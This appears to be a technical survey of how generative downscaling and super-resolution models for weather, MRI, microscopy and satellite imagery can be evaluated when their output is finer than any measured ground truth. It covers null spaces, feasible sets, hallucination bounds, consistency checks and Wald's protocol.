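# Evaluating generative models whose outputs are finer than any available ground truth

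## When is an output finer than any available ground truth?

Generative downscaling and super-resolution models turn a coarse or blurred record into a detailed one. Meteorologists apply them to forecasts and climate simulations, medical researchers to scans from fast or cheap scanners, and biologists to microscope images. Researchers usually evaluate such a model by comparing its output with a better measurement of the same thing, called the ground truth. Often no such measurement exists, because the output has more detail than anything an instrument recorded.

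Wind maps are one example. The US weather agency NOAA runs a forecast model called HRRR on a grid of 3 km cells, which is a high resolution for operational forecasting. But wind varies within a cell as air speeds up over ridges and cold air pools in valleys, and a fire crew may care about a single hillside. *Vernier* (Shah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that turns the HRRR forecast into a map with a value every 100 m, so that each coarse cell becomes 900 pixels. There is no measured 100 m wind map to compare it with, and weather stations are sparse. The evaluation uses square tiles of 20,736 pixels, of which on average 0.02%, or about four pixels, have a valid observation. A model could match all four and still be badly wrong across the rest of the tile.

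An output is finer than its ground truth when it shows structure (a gust behind a ridge, a fold in the brain) at scales where no available measurement of the same thing at the same time shows any. More pixels alone are not enough. A 3 km forecast can be interpolated onto a 100 m grid, but interpolation adds no weather, as Fahad, Breen and colleagues note in *MERRA-Flow* (2026). *Climate downscaling with likelihood functional flow matching* (2026) describes a borderline case, a model that learned from temperature observations on a 1 km grid but can be queried every 0.25 km. The temperature field continues smoothly down to that spacing, but the paper states that the extra detail is not new information, since no observations finer than 1 km constrain it.

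### From a coarse input to a fine output

Meteorologists call the step from a coarse field to a fine one downscaling. Benestad (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and downscaling global climate model future projections*, complains that the literature often uses the word loosely. The paper distinguishes downscaling from interpolation and from bias adjustment, which only gives a model's output the same statistics as observations. Downscaling in this sense uses knowledge of how small scales depend on large ones, such as how the strength of a west wind and the height of a ridge affect conditions in the valley behind the ridge.

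Super-resolution is the counterpart of downscaling for images. It produces finer detail than the recorded image has. The two terms overlap. *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX* (Rampal, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), a report from an international programme that coordinates regional climate projections, uses "super-resolution" for a simple kind of downscaling in which the network's only input is a coarsened version of the field it has to sharpen.

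Both tasks begin with a forward operator, the rule by which fine-scale reality becomes the coarse input. On a weather grid it may be no more than averaging over each cell. For MRI, Khateri, Vasylechko and colleagues (2025), in *MRI Super-Resolution with Deep Learning*, write it as

$$y = (\Gamma(x) \circledast \kappa)\downarrow_s + \, n$$

Here $x$ is the fine image and $y$ the scan. The operator moves or distorts the image geometrically ($\Gamma$), blurs it ($\kappa$), keeps only every $s$-th sample and adds noise ($n$). Computing $y$ from $x$ is easy, but many fine images give the same scan, which makes it hard to recover $x$. The realistic images among them, called the feasible set, may differ in exactly the detail someone wants to see.

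Something has to choose among them. That is the job of the prior, which is whatever the method assumes or has learned about typical fine detail. Older methods wrote the prior by hand. They searched for the $x$ that minimises

$$\|y - H(x)\|^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

where $H$ is the forward operator without its noise. The first term penalises disagreement with the input, $R$ penalises images that look untypical (too jagged, for instance), and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Deep-learning methods pick up the prior from examples instead, commonly pairs of coarse and fine images. For fluorescence microscopy Ray, Galinova and Jug (2025), in *ResMatching*, describe the whole enterprise as a search for a prior that can extrapolate fine patterns the microscope never imaged, and they ask readers to treat the results as "informed hypotheses" rather than as ground truth.

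### A cell with two pixels

A toy example with two pixels contains most of the difficulty. A coarse cell covers two fine pixels, with values $m+d$ and $m-d$. The number $d$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The forward operator is the average, so the input is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m+d)+(m-d)\big] = m.$$

The input determines $m$ exactly but gives no information about $d$. For example, $m$ could be the mean wind over the cell, and $d$ could determine which of two slopes gets the stronger wind. If the prior is also perfect, a model trained on enough of these cells has learned that the pixels always differ by 2 and that both orders are equally common.

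Now give the cell to a regression model, here a network that returns one answer and that trains by making its squared error as small as possible. For the left pixel it must pick some number $a$, and its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m+1-a)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(m-1-a)^2 = (a-m)^2 + 1.$$

This is smallest at $a = m$, and the same holds for the right pixel. So the model returns $(m, m)$, the average of the two possible cells, even though that cell never occurs. Weather networks do this on a larger scale. Fahad and colleagues explain that where several fine-scale outcomes are possible, a network that minimises squared error returns a smooth average of them. Rampal and colleagues add that such networks tend to underestimate extremes, as one would expect of an average.

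A generative model returns a sample. For the two-pixel cell it outputs $(m+1, m-1)$ or $(m-1, m+1)$, each half the time. One way to build such a model is flow matching, the method that Fahad and colleagues use to take forecasts from cells of about 25 km to a 3 km grid. Training takes a field of random noise $X_0$ and a fine-scale target $X_1$ and mixes them along a straight line,

$$X_t = (1-t)X_0 + tX_1,$$

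with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The network sees the mixture and the coarse input, and learns to predict the direction of travel, $X_1 - X_0$. To produce an output, one starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps until $t$ reaches 1. Different noise leads to a different field. A set of outputs for one input is an ensemble, and each output is a member. Averaging many members of the two-pixel cell cancels the $+1$s against the $-1$s and gives $(m, m)$ again, the regression answer.

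Every member looks like a real cell. Its pixels differ by 2, as real ones do, and average to $m$, as the input requires. But half of the time a member puts the strong wind on the wrong slope and is off by 2 at both pixels, whereas the regression output is always off by 1. No expert could tell the right members from the wrong ones by looking, because the same two pictures appear in both groups. Telling them apart requires knowing $d$, which the input does not contain.

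Researchers call invented detail of this sort hallucination, though they disagree about where it starts. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) applies the word to content that the reconstruction introduced or strongly amplified, that looks meaningful rather than like noise, and that is unfaithful to the true image. Some of this content is visible as an artifact in the output alone, while the rest looks reasonable until someone compares it with the true image. *Hallucination Score* (2025) is more lenient, since sharp details that do not seem out of place can rate as low in hallucination whether or not they match the true image. A reversed two-pixel cell is a hallucination under the strict definition but barely one under the lenient definition. The lenient definition may be good enough for sharpening a holiday photograph. A radiologist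 needs the strict one, because a plausible lesion that the patient does not have is among the most harmful things the software could add. Neither definition covers blur, because the output $(m, m)$ is a poor picture of the cell but contains no invented detail.

### Four ways for the truth to be missing

Sometimes fine ground truth exists, but only for other places or times. Rainfall over Africa is an example. Brempong, Hassen and colleagues (2025) report that most African countries do not have a single working weather radar, with South Africa the notable exception. A radar in orbit maps rain there at a resolution of about 5 km, but it covers only a narrow strip at a time and revisits a place only about every 2.5 days. Their model, *Oya*, estimates rain from the images of weather satellites that photograph the clouds continuously. It therefore trains on the moments when the orbiting radar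 passed through those satellites' view. At any other time, its user has only the cloud images and has to trust that clouds and rain are related as they were during the passes.

For the 100 m wind map, ground truth exists for the right place and hour, but only at scattered points. A station's reading establishes the wind near the station, but what it implies about the next ridge depends on assumptions about terrain. The stations are also a skewed sample, because they cluster in populated areas and at airports, as Shah and colleagues observe. Fire crews often work elsewhere.

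Medical imaging more often faces a third situation, in which the fine truth comes only from another instrument. In *You Cannot Recover What Was Never Measured*, Khole, Handa and colleagues (2026) study portable MRI scanners with a weak magnetic field of 64 millitesla. Generative models can make images from these scanners resemble those from a 3-tesla scanner, but checking the detail requires scanning the same person in both machines and aligning the two scans. Khole and colleagues allow only rigid movements when they measure how much the scans share, because a flexible warp could create agreement that was not in the original scans. They ask whether the fine structure in the output belongs to this subject or is only a plausible sample from the population, the same question as in the two-pixel example. Portable scanners matter most for patients who cannot get to the larger one, so the comparison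 is unavailable in the cases where people will rely on the output.

In microscopy, using the higher-resolution instrument may require killing the sample. Diffraction keeps traditional fluorescence microscopes from resolving anything much below 200 nm, according to *CLEM-Reg*, while electron microscopes resolve structures orders of magnitude smaller. But the electron methods that Fenech and Bykov (2025) list in *There and back again* work on cells that have been fixed in resin or frozen solid, often in thin slices. Hamilton, Levis and Hagen (2026), in *Correlative Scanning Electron and Super-Resolution Structured Illumination Microscopy*, therefore imaged a piece of mammalian tissue with light before treating it chemically for the electron microscope. This order allows a comparison at only one moment, so a video of a living cell cannot have a matching electron micrograph for every frame.

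Finally, the truth may not exist yet. Suppose a planner wants to know how heavy the worst cloudbursts over one valley will be in 2080. Global climate models are too coarse for valleys, so the planner downscales one. Benestad points out that decades will pass before anyone learns whether such projections were realistic, whereas weather forecasters can regularly check their forecasts against outcomes and learn from them. Even in 2080, there will be no observed map that should match a simulated one, because a projection describes the statistics of weather and its simulated days don't correspond to particular real days.

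For now, researchers use the output of a high-resolution model in place of observations. In this perfect-model test, which *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) also calls a pseudo-reality experiment, the downscaler has to reproduce scenarios or extremes that were left out of its training. The evaluator then has the truth at every pixel, but only for the simulated world.

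### When the reference is the weaker party

Evaluators usually have a reference, meaning data that stand in for the truth, but the reference can be worse than the output being tested.

If the reference for the two-pixel cell comes from an instrument that blurs the pixels together and records $(m, m)$, the regression output now gets a perfect score, and the true cell is scored as off by 1 at each pixel. *Toward Generalized Image Quality Assessment* (2025) describes the same reversal for photographs. Standard scores assume a perfect reference, and when the reference has flaws, they can favour the image nearest to it over a better one. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) finds that four such metrics assume a reference that is free of artifacts and correctly aligned with the output.

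Noise in the reference is less harmful. If the instrument adds an independent random error of variance $\sigma^2$ to each pixel, even the true cell has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$, so scores stop improving before the output is right, or at least before anyone can tell that it is. The noise averages out when two models are compared over many cases.

Bias in a reference does not average out. *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG* (2026) describes networks that estimate daily rain over West Africa, trained to match a satellite product called IMERG. They learn to reproduce IMERG, "errors included". In the forest zone, earlier versions of IMERG overestimated rain from weak convection and underestimated it from strong storm systems. A model that correctly estimated the rain from a violent storm would score worse against a reference with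 that fault than a model that reproduced the underestimate.

Using more than one reference partly remedies the problem. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) scores forecasts against three rainfall datasets, because no single dataset over Africa is unambiguous truth, and treats the disagreement among them as a sign of how uncertain the observations are. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) evaluates its global forecasting model against analyses, which are gridded estimates of the current weather. Because different forecasting systems start from slightly different analyses, it also evaluates the model against weather stations whose data were not used in training.

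Sometimes the only reference with enough detail is another model's output. Fahad and colleagues score their 3 km fields against a simulation with a resolution of about 2 km. The simulation's large-scale weather follows the observed weather, but its kilometre-scale structure develops freely. They note that skill against this reference therefore measures fidelity to a simulation, not to observations.

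## How much fine detail can the input support?

Anyone who knows the forward operator can work out, without a reference, which changes to the fine image would alter the input. For example, if adding a farmhouse to a satellite image would alter its coarse version, then the coarse version contains evidence about the farmhouse. Otherwise, any farmhouse in the output comes from the prior.

### The part of an image that leaves no trace

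Many forward operators, such as averaging over grid cells, are linear, meaning that the coarse version of a sum of two images is the sum of their coarse versions. For a linear operator $H$, the changes to the fine image that leave the coarse input unchanged form the null space, the set of all $v$ with $Hv = 0$. In the two-pixel cell these are the pairs $(v, -v)$, because raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount does not affect the average. If the 3 km wind forecast were an exact average of the 900 pixels that *Vernier* puts in each cell, it would fix one number per cell and leave 899 free.

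An accelerated MRI scan has a different null space. MRI scanners measure how strongly spatial frequencies (patterns of stripes, each with a certain spacing and direction) contribute to the image, and an accelerated scan skips most of them to save time. Adding any pattern made only of skipped frequencies to the image would not change the recorded data.

Every image splits into a part that the input determines and a part in the null space. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model*, write the split as

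$$x = H^\dagger H x + (I - H^\dagger H)\,x.$$

Here $I$ leaves an image unchanged, and $H^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $H$. When $H$ averages the pixels in each cell, $H^\dagger$ copies the coarse value into every pixel of the cell. For example, the two-pixel cell $(m+1, m-1)$ is the sum of $(m, m)$, which the input determines, and $(1, -1)$, which it does not.

The null space alone exaggerates the difficulty, because most of the images it allows are unrealistic. It also ignores noise, which can hide a change that does alter the input, but only slightly. The feasible set takes both into account. For an input $y$ and noise of size less than $\varepsilon$, it is

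$$F_y = \{\,x \text{ realistic} : \|H(x) - y\| < \varepsilon\,\}.$$

More noise makes this set larger, and a stricter idea of what is realistic makes it smaller.

### The error that no method can avoid

The two-pixel cell has no noise, so for an input $m$ its feasible set contains exactly two cells, $(m+1, m-1)$ and $(m-1, m+1)$. The distance between them is $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.83$. This is the diameter of the feasible set, the largest distance between any two of its members. Call the two cells $x$ and $x'$, and let $a$ be any single answer. The direct route from $x$ to $x'$ cannot be longer than the route through $a$:

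$$2.83 \le \|x - a\| + \|a - x'\|.$$

At least one of the distances on the right is therefore 1.41 or more. The regression output $(m, m)$ meets this limit exactly because it is 1.41 from both cells. A sampled output is either correct or off by 2.83.

The same argument works for any forward operator. The worst-case kernel size of a problem is the largest diameter of the feasible set over all possible inputs ("kernel" is another word for null space). *On the existence of optimal multi-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* (2023) shows that every method has a worst-case error of at least half this size. The bound depends on the forward operator, the noise and the set of realistic images, so a bigger network or better training cannot lower it.

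Users often care more about typical errors than about the worst one, so Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2025) derive a version for averages in *Average Kernel Sizes*. The average error must be at least half the average distance between members of the same feasible set. They computed this bound for 119 satellite images in a task that required increasing the resolution fourfold. To find other fine images that fit the same inputs, they reversed the sign of each image's null-space part, which would swap the pixels in the two-pixel cell. With these alternatives included, no method could have a root-mean-square error below 145. Bicubic interpolation, which only draws smooth curves through the coarse pixels, had an error of 161, and a generative model had an error of 184.

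On the 119 original images alone, the generative model's error fell to 166, while interpolation's barely changed. The model's invented detail therefore resembled the real images more than the reversed ones, which suggests that the reversed images are not quite as realistic as the originals and that the floor for real scenes is somewhat below 145. The model's error on the originals was still no smaller than the 160 for bicubic interpolation.

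The second test in *Average Kernel Sizes* concerns microscopes that locate single glowing molecules from noisy camera images. The lower bound on the error was 1.9 nm under the best imaging conditions and 8.2 nm under the worst. Averaging all the positions compatible with a recording gave errors of 2.6 and 11.6 nm, while picking the most probable position gave 3.6 and 16.9 nm. As in the two-pixel cell, choosing one sharp answer reduces accuracy on average.

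### When a method has to invent

A lower bound on error does not imply hallucination, because a blurred output can reach the bound without containing invented detail. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) work out when a method does invent detail. They consider a true image $x$ and a detail $\delta$, such as a cyst, for which $x + \delta$ would also look realistic. They say a method transfers the detail if, given the input from $x$, it returns images close to $x + \delta$ and far from $x$.

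Suppose the method is consistent, meaning that its outputs reproduce the input to within the noise. Then it can transfer only details that are almost invisible in the input:

$$\|H(x + \delta) - H(x)\| \le 2\varepsilon.$$

This holds because the coarse versions of the true image and the false output are each within $\varepsilon$ of the same input, so they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. A consistent method therefore cannot invent a large tumour that would clearly alter the recorded data.

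Whether a method wrongly adds a nearly invisible detail depends on how well it performs when the detail is really there. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a consistent method with realistic outputs transfers a detail $\delta$ to an image $x$ exactly when it is too accurate on $x + \delta$, meaning that its error is at most half the size of the detail across the relevant noise. Both images lead to the same inputs, so a method that reproduces the detail when it is present also adds it when it is absent. In the two-pixel cell, a method that always returns $(m+1, m-1)$ is perfect on half of all cells and therefore off by 2.83 on the rest. The theorem lets evaluators test for hallucination without knowing the truth behind a given output, by finding a detail that the method reproduces well and showing that the same image without it would be realistic and fit the same input.

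Another of their theorems applies when a method's outputs for some input are realistic and consistent and all lie within a distance $\eta$ of one another, where $\eta$ is less than half the diameter of the feasible set. There is then a feasible truth for which the method hallucinates a detail of size $\eta$. The reason is that any output $z$ belongs to the feasible set, and because the set is more than $2\eta$ across, some other member $x$ lies more than $\eta$ away from $z$. If $x$ is the truth, the outputs cluster around the wrong image, and $z - x$ is the invented detail. The same holds for methods whose outputs change little when the noise changes, so training a network on noisy inputs to make it stable does not prevent these hallucinations.

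The theorem shows that some feasible truth would make the output false, but it doesn't give the probability that the actual patient is such a case. A method can avoid this result by returning a blur, which is not realistic, or an ensemble as widely spread as the feasible set, provided users can trust the spread. A realistic and consistent output cannot be wrong by more than the diameter of the feasible set. Reducing that diameter requires changing the problem by using a better instrument, reducing noise or adding an input.

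### Estimating a feasible set from data

Nobody has a list of all realistic brains, so Iagaru and colleagues use two algorithms to estimate the diameter of each input's feasible set from a library of fine images. The first applies the forward operator to every image in the library and records which results match a given input to within the noise. The matching images are the known members of that input's feasible set. The algorithm also computes the distance between any two images that share a feasible set. The second algorithm reports the largest such distance for each input.

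The estimate can be too small but never too large, because the sample is part of the whole set and may miss its most distant pair. Suppose a library contains three two-pixel cells with the average $m$. With probability 1/4, all three have the stronger wind on the same side, and the estimated diameter is 0 instead of 2.83. The paper proves that the estimate approaches the true diameter from below as the library grows. Half the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error, but the full estimate is not a safe upper bound. If the algorithm finds one matching image or none, the estimate gives no information about how ambiguous the input is.

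Researchers took more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, a public collection of raw MRI scanner data, and simulated scans eight times faster than normal. They did not know what noise level was realistic, so they looked for the pairs of slices with the most similar inputs. Even for these pairs, a reconstruction network recovered details that distinguished one slice from the other. The inputs evidently differed by more than noise, and the automatic search had to stop there.

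They then built feasible images by hand. They cut a detail out of one scan, kept only the part in the null space and blended that into another scan. The altered scan looked realistic in four of five examples: added blood vessels, removed blood vessels, a replaced ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity in the middle of the brain) and a cyst of the pineal gland. The network, a standard U-Net, returned nearly the same image as before each change. If the scan with the cyst were the patient's, the network would miss the cyst. The fifth detail was a mass, which the projection badly distorted. Much of the mass shows in the input, so a consistent method could not have invented it there.

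The team swapped the ventricles in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 pairs whose inputs were similar enough and whose reconstructions were consistent and similar enough to each other. For each pair, they took the larger of the network's errors against the two possible truths. This larger error was rarely as low as half the diameter, but it was of the same order of magnitude. In some cases it exceeded the full diameter, which is impossible in theory if the feasible set is complete and the outputs are realistic and consistent. A set of two images only crudely approximates all the brains that fit a scan. The selection also removed pairs that the network could tell apart, so the result applies to the ambiguous scans, not to MRI in general.

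The algorithms had more data to use in a test on satellite images. The Sentinel-2 satellites photograph land in 10 m pixels, which the test model sharpens to 2.5 m. The researchers had only 179 pairs of images, too few for any two to match. But each coarse pixel depends only on nearby fine pixels, so they cut the images into more than 160,000 patches of 16 by 16 fine pixels. Many different fine patches then matched the same coarse one. In a random sample of 1,000 patches, the model's worst-case errors were close to the lower bound. Its outputs were near the middle of the feasible set and so lacked sharp detail, like the regression model's output for the two-pixel cell.

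The researchers pasted details into these images and produced one pair that showed the same buildings in good repair and in ruins, with practically identical coarse versions. No method could be used to determine from the coarse version which image was true. When the researchers tried to remove a group of houses in the same way, the projection only blurred them, so the coarse image does contain evidence of the houses.

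Cutting images into patches introduces an error in the opposite direction. It can overstate the ambiguity that remains in a whole image, even though the method's sample of patches is incomplete. For some forest patches, the algorithm found farmland as a possible alternative. Farmland is unlikely in the middle of a forest, and a model whose input includes the surrounding trees could use them to reject that alternative.

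### Comparing the output with the input

The simplest use of the forward operator is the consistency check. We apply $H$ to the output, subtract the input and see whether the remainder is larger than the noise. For the two-pixel cell, we average the two output pixels and compare the result with $m$. An output of $(m+3, m+1)$ fails because its average is $m+2$. The check takes almost no compute, and every failure is a real error if the operator and the input are right.

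Developers can also build the check into the model. Harder, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Hard-Constrained Deep Learning for Climate Downscaling*, add a final layer to the network that shifts all $n$ pixels of a cell by the same amount:

$$x_j = \tilde{x}_j + y - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde{x}_i.$$

Here $\tilde{x}_j$ is a pixel before the correction and $y$ is the coarse value. If the coarse value is 5 and the raw pixels are 7 and 4, their average is 5.5. The layer subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and returns 6.5 and 3.5, which average to 5. The pixels still differ by 3, so the layer has not changed the null-space part. Other versions of the layer multiply instead of adding, and one also keeps quantities such as water content from becoming negative.

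Harder and colleagues found that these layers improved accuracy on several climate datasets and with several types of network. One would expect this when the input is a true average of the fine field, because the layer removes the errors that the network makes in the part of the image that the input determines.

Wang and colleagues do something similar with a diffusion model, which, like flow matching, turns noise into an image step by step. At every step their sampler forms an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the finished image and replaces it with

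$$H^\dagger y + (I - H^\dagger H)\,\hat{x}.$$

When there is no noise, applying $H$ to this expression gives $y$ for any $\hat{x}$. The diffusion model fills the null space with realistic content, and every output passes the consistency check by construction, so passing is not evidence that the fine detail is correct.

The limitation also applies to models without a built-in constraint. Both orders of the two-pixel cell average to $m$, so both pass. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* therefore reports agreement with the input only as context and asks people to compare the visible details with the true image. The underlying idea dates back to at least 2021, when Bhadra and colleagues proposed splitting the error of a tomographic image into a measurable part and a null-space part, according to Iagaru and colleagues. Computing the null-space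 part required the true image.

In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder it is to find hallucinations that agree with the input. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the input and extrinsic if it is compatible with it. To get labelled examples of both, they took 1,450 brain slices, simulated how a low-field scanner would record them, and steered a diffusion model into inventing structures in chosen patches. They made intrinsic hallucinations by pushing the patch away from agreement with the input, and extrinsic ones by keeping that agreement while pushing the patch away from the true image. Two experts who saw these images mixed with ordinary reconstructions told them apart with 50.5% accuracy, which is about chance.

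The mean squared errors inside the patches were as follows.

| Content of the patch | Error against the input | Error against the true image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reconstruction | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Hallucination that contradicts the input | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| Hallucination compatible with the input | 0.003 | 0.041 |

The compatible hallucinations matched the input twice as well as the ordinary reconstructions did but were almost twice as far from the ground truth. Ranking the images by the consistency check would therefore have put these hallucinations first.

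Kim and colleagues then trained a detector network to classify whether an output contains a hallucination, given only the input and the output. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated image above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The detector reached 0.91 on hallucinations that contradict the input and 0.77 on those compatible with it. It reached 0.73 on 300 hand-labelled images from three ordinary restoration models.

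An AUC of 0.77 is compatible with the claim that the input contains no evidence about the null space, because the detector may be using other evidence. *HalluGen* created its hallucinations by pushing images away from the truth, so the results may be slightly less typical of real brains than the truth is, or may carry traces of the procedure. A detector can pick up either. It would have less to detect if a model sampled perfectly from the feasible set, and in the two-pixel cell, where a wrong output looks exactly like a right one, no detector could beat 0.5. The 0.73 on ordinary outputs is more relevant to practice, but it depends on human labels, and two experts who marked hallucinated patches in 50 images agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

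### When the operator or the input is wrong

Everything so far assumes a known forward operator, which is reasonable for some instruments. A telescope pixel, for example, adds up the photons that fall on it, so its value is a sum over smaller areas. By contrast, Harder and colleagues note that blurred or compressed images may have no known equation relating coarse to fine, in which case their layers do not apply. *HalluGen* simulates its low-field scanner with a change of contrast, a fourfold reduction in resolution and a blur. If a real scanner works differently, a faithful output could fail a check based on that simulation, and an unfaithful one could pass.

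Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, evaluate textures in a model's output without a forward operator. They put intervals around the textures and set the widths using image pairs for which the truth is known, so that the intervals contain the true texture with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *CHEM* then measures how far the truth falls outside the intervals. The guarantee covers only new images from the same population as the pairs, and calculating the score also requires the truth. The method can therefore help someone choose between models on test data, but it cannot certify a detail that nobody has measured.

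With climate models, the input itself can also be biased. Suppose the coarse model overestimates wind speed and reports $m + 0.5$ for a two-pixel cell whose true average is $m$. The true values $(m+1, m-1)$ then fail the consistency check, while the false values $(m+1.5, m-0.5)$ pass. Widening the tolerance to 0.5 would let the true values pass, but it would also enlarge the feasible set, so the check would reject fewer wrong outputs.

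Many studies avoid the issue by averaging a fine field to make the input, so the two agree exactly. Harder and colleagues did this with some of their data, while other datasets pair fine simulations with separately run coarse ones, which need not agree. Their paper also describes model output statistics, a branch of downscaling that learns to map a model's output directly to observations, correcting biases in the process. Such a method departs from its input on purpose, so it may fail a strict consistency check while working as intended.

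### Does a strong prior settle the matter?

Brains and landscapes are far from arbitrary, so a good prior can in principle rule out nearly everything in the null space by limiting the feasible set to realistic images. The answer is unique if no two different realistic images have the same coarse version, which means that their difference never lies in the null space. Mathematicians proved results of this kind in the theory of compressed sensing, developed in the 2000s, for images with a compact description, such as those that a small number of wavelets can represent. With noise, the coarse versions of any two realistic images must lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart.

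Iagaru and colleagues reduced the images in MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained a network to restore them. The operator has a large null space, but no two digits in the collection have exactly the same coarse version, so the estimated worst-case kernel size is zero. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly and with no hallucinations. It also restored 1s, 3s and 4s, which it had not been trained on. With noise, it turned some digits into others, and did so more often as the noise increased. The noise was tiny compared with the images (0.3 and 0.6 in the paper's units), but the closest coarse digits are only 0.2 to 0.4 apart.

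A prior that distinguishes images by such small differences in the input is also fragile. Suppose two-pixel cells with the stronger wind on the left have an average of $m + 0.01$, and the others an average of $m - 0.01$. No two realistic cells now share an input, and a network can learn to infer the order from the second decimal. It then amplifies an input difference of 0.02 about 140 times, to an output difference of 2.83, so noise of 0.02 is enough to swap the slopes. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in general, a method that recovers two images whose difference lies close to the null space must be unstable.

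Ordinary random noise can cause the effect without an adversary. Antun and colleagues, also in 2020, had used perturbations designed to cause severe artifacts, whereas *The troublesome kernel* tests random noise. Among 100 random draws, the researchers found one that made an MRI network produce a false dark area. An older reconstruction method, which favours images with a compact description, did not produce the artifact on the same data.

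A prior often makes some members of the feasible set unlikely without excluding them. Suppose the stronger wind is on the left in 90% of two-pixel cells. A model that always puts it there does much better than chance, but the feasible set still has a diameter of 2.83, and the model's error equals that full diameter in the other 10% of cells. The worst-case kernel size does not depend on probability, so it is a harsh standard for someone who needs good maps on average. It suits a radiologist better, because scans are often done to look for the rare case.

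Additional evidence can narrow the set of fine-scale outputs consistent with the input. If the stronger wind is always on the windward slope, a model given a terrain map and the wind direction can determine where the stronger wind belongs, leaving one possible output. Its reliability then depends on the rule about slopes, which someone has to establish from measurements elsewhere.

A prior can also exclude the true image. In *The troublesome kernel*, a network trained only on pictures of ellipses received data from a picture that also contained a bird and a logo. The network erased both and distorted the ellipse above them. Medical priors can have similar gaps. The diffusion model behind *HalluGen* was trained on data from healthy adults, and the paper warns that its hallucinations may not resemble those in images of patients.

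A narrower prior can make the remaining errors harder to spot. According to the supplement to *HalluGen*, a diffusion model trained on a single class of industrial object produced coherent false details. A model trained on many classes with the same settings often produced implausible artifacts, which an inspector would have been more likely to notice.

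## Do tests on artificially coarsened data carry over to real use?

The most common way to test a downscaling or super-resolution model is to coarsen good data, run the model on the coarse version and score the output against the original. Sinha, Benton and Emami (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Neural Operators at Zero-Shot Weather Downscaling*, did this with wind maps from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather on a grid of about 25 km. They shrank each map from 720 by 1,440 pixels to 90 by 180 and trained several networks to restore it. Interpolation had a mean squared error of 1.23 (in m²/s²), while the best network reached 0.37. The score covers every pixel on Earth and requires no new weather stations.

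Results from tests on artificially coarsened data carry over to real use only if the real task resembles the artificial one. A user's coarse data may not be a blurred copy of any finer data. The user may also want finer detail than the test data contained, or need the model in a region where no fine data exist.

### Wald's protocol

Satellite imaging has the best-known version of the test. The SPOT satellites of the 1990s recorded black-and-white images with 10 m pixels, but their three colour bands had 20 m pixels. Combining the two into a 10 m colour image is called pansharpening, and there is no real 10 m colour image to compare the result with. Wald, Ranchin and Mangolini (1997), in *Fusion of Satellite Images of Different Spatial Resolutions*, proposed moving the whole problem one step coarser:

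1. Coarsen the black-and-white image from 10 m to 20 m and the colour image from 20 m to 40 m.
2. Run the method on this pair to get a colour image at 20 m.
3. Compare it with the real colour image at 20 m.

Wald's protocol also checks the 10 m output for consistency with the 20 m input. The review *Hyperspectral pansharpening* (2015) calls the two requirements consistency and synthesis. Synthesis means the output should match what the same sensor would have recorded at the higher resolution.

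The synthesis test measures quality at 20 m, but users receive the image at 10 m. The test therefore assumes that the relation between 40 m and 20 m detail also holds between 20 m and 10 m. Wald and colleagues had concluded from earlier research that quality depends unpredictably on resolution, so they repeated the test one step coarser, restoring 40 m images from 80 m ones. For their best method on a scene of Barcelona, the standard deviation of the error was 2.2 at 40 m and 1.9 at 20 m. Across three methods and a few other scenes, quality was also always better at 20 m, and the methods always ranked in the same order. They thought it reasonable to assume similar quality at 10 m but acknowledged that they had not proved it.

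The score depends heavily on the choice of scene. In the sea off Barcelona, all the variation came from structures larger than 40 m, but in the city, half came from smaller ones. A method could do well over water without restoring anything, so Wald and colleagues recommend testing mainly on cities and small fields.

For the 100 m wind map, Wald's protocol would mean averaging the 3 km forecast into 90 km cells and trying to restore the 3 km forecast from them. But winds at those scales depend on weather fronts and whole mountain ranges, while the 100 m map depends on single ridges. In the two-pixel example, suppose that neighbouring cells have averages of $M+1$ on the windward side and $M-1$ on the other, but that the pixels inside a cell differ from its average by only 0.25. A model that learns the rule for cells gets a perfect score in the coarse test. Given a cell with average $m$, it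 then returns $(m+1, m-1)$ when the truth is $(m+0.25, m-0.25)$. Its error at each pixel is 0.75, three times as large as if it had returned $(m, m)$, yet it passes the consistency check because its two values average to $m$.

### When the artificial blur differs from the real one

The evaluator has to choose how to coarsen the data. Wald and colleagues compared several reasonable filters and found the results differed by only a few percent. But *Multi-spectral Image Panchromatic Sharpening, Outcome and Process Quality Assessment Protocol* (2017) calls the choice crucial, because with the wrong filter the score on coarsened images may not match how good the full-resolution image looks.

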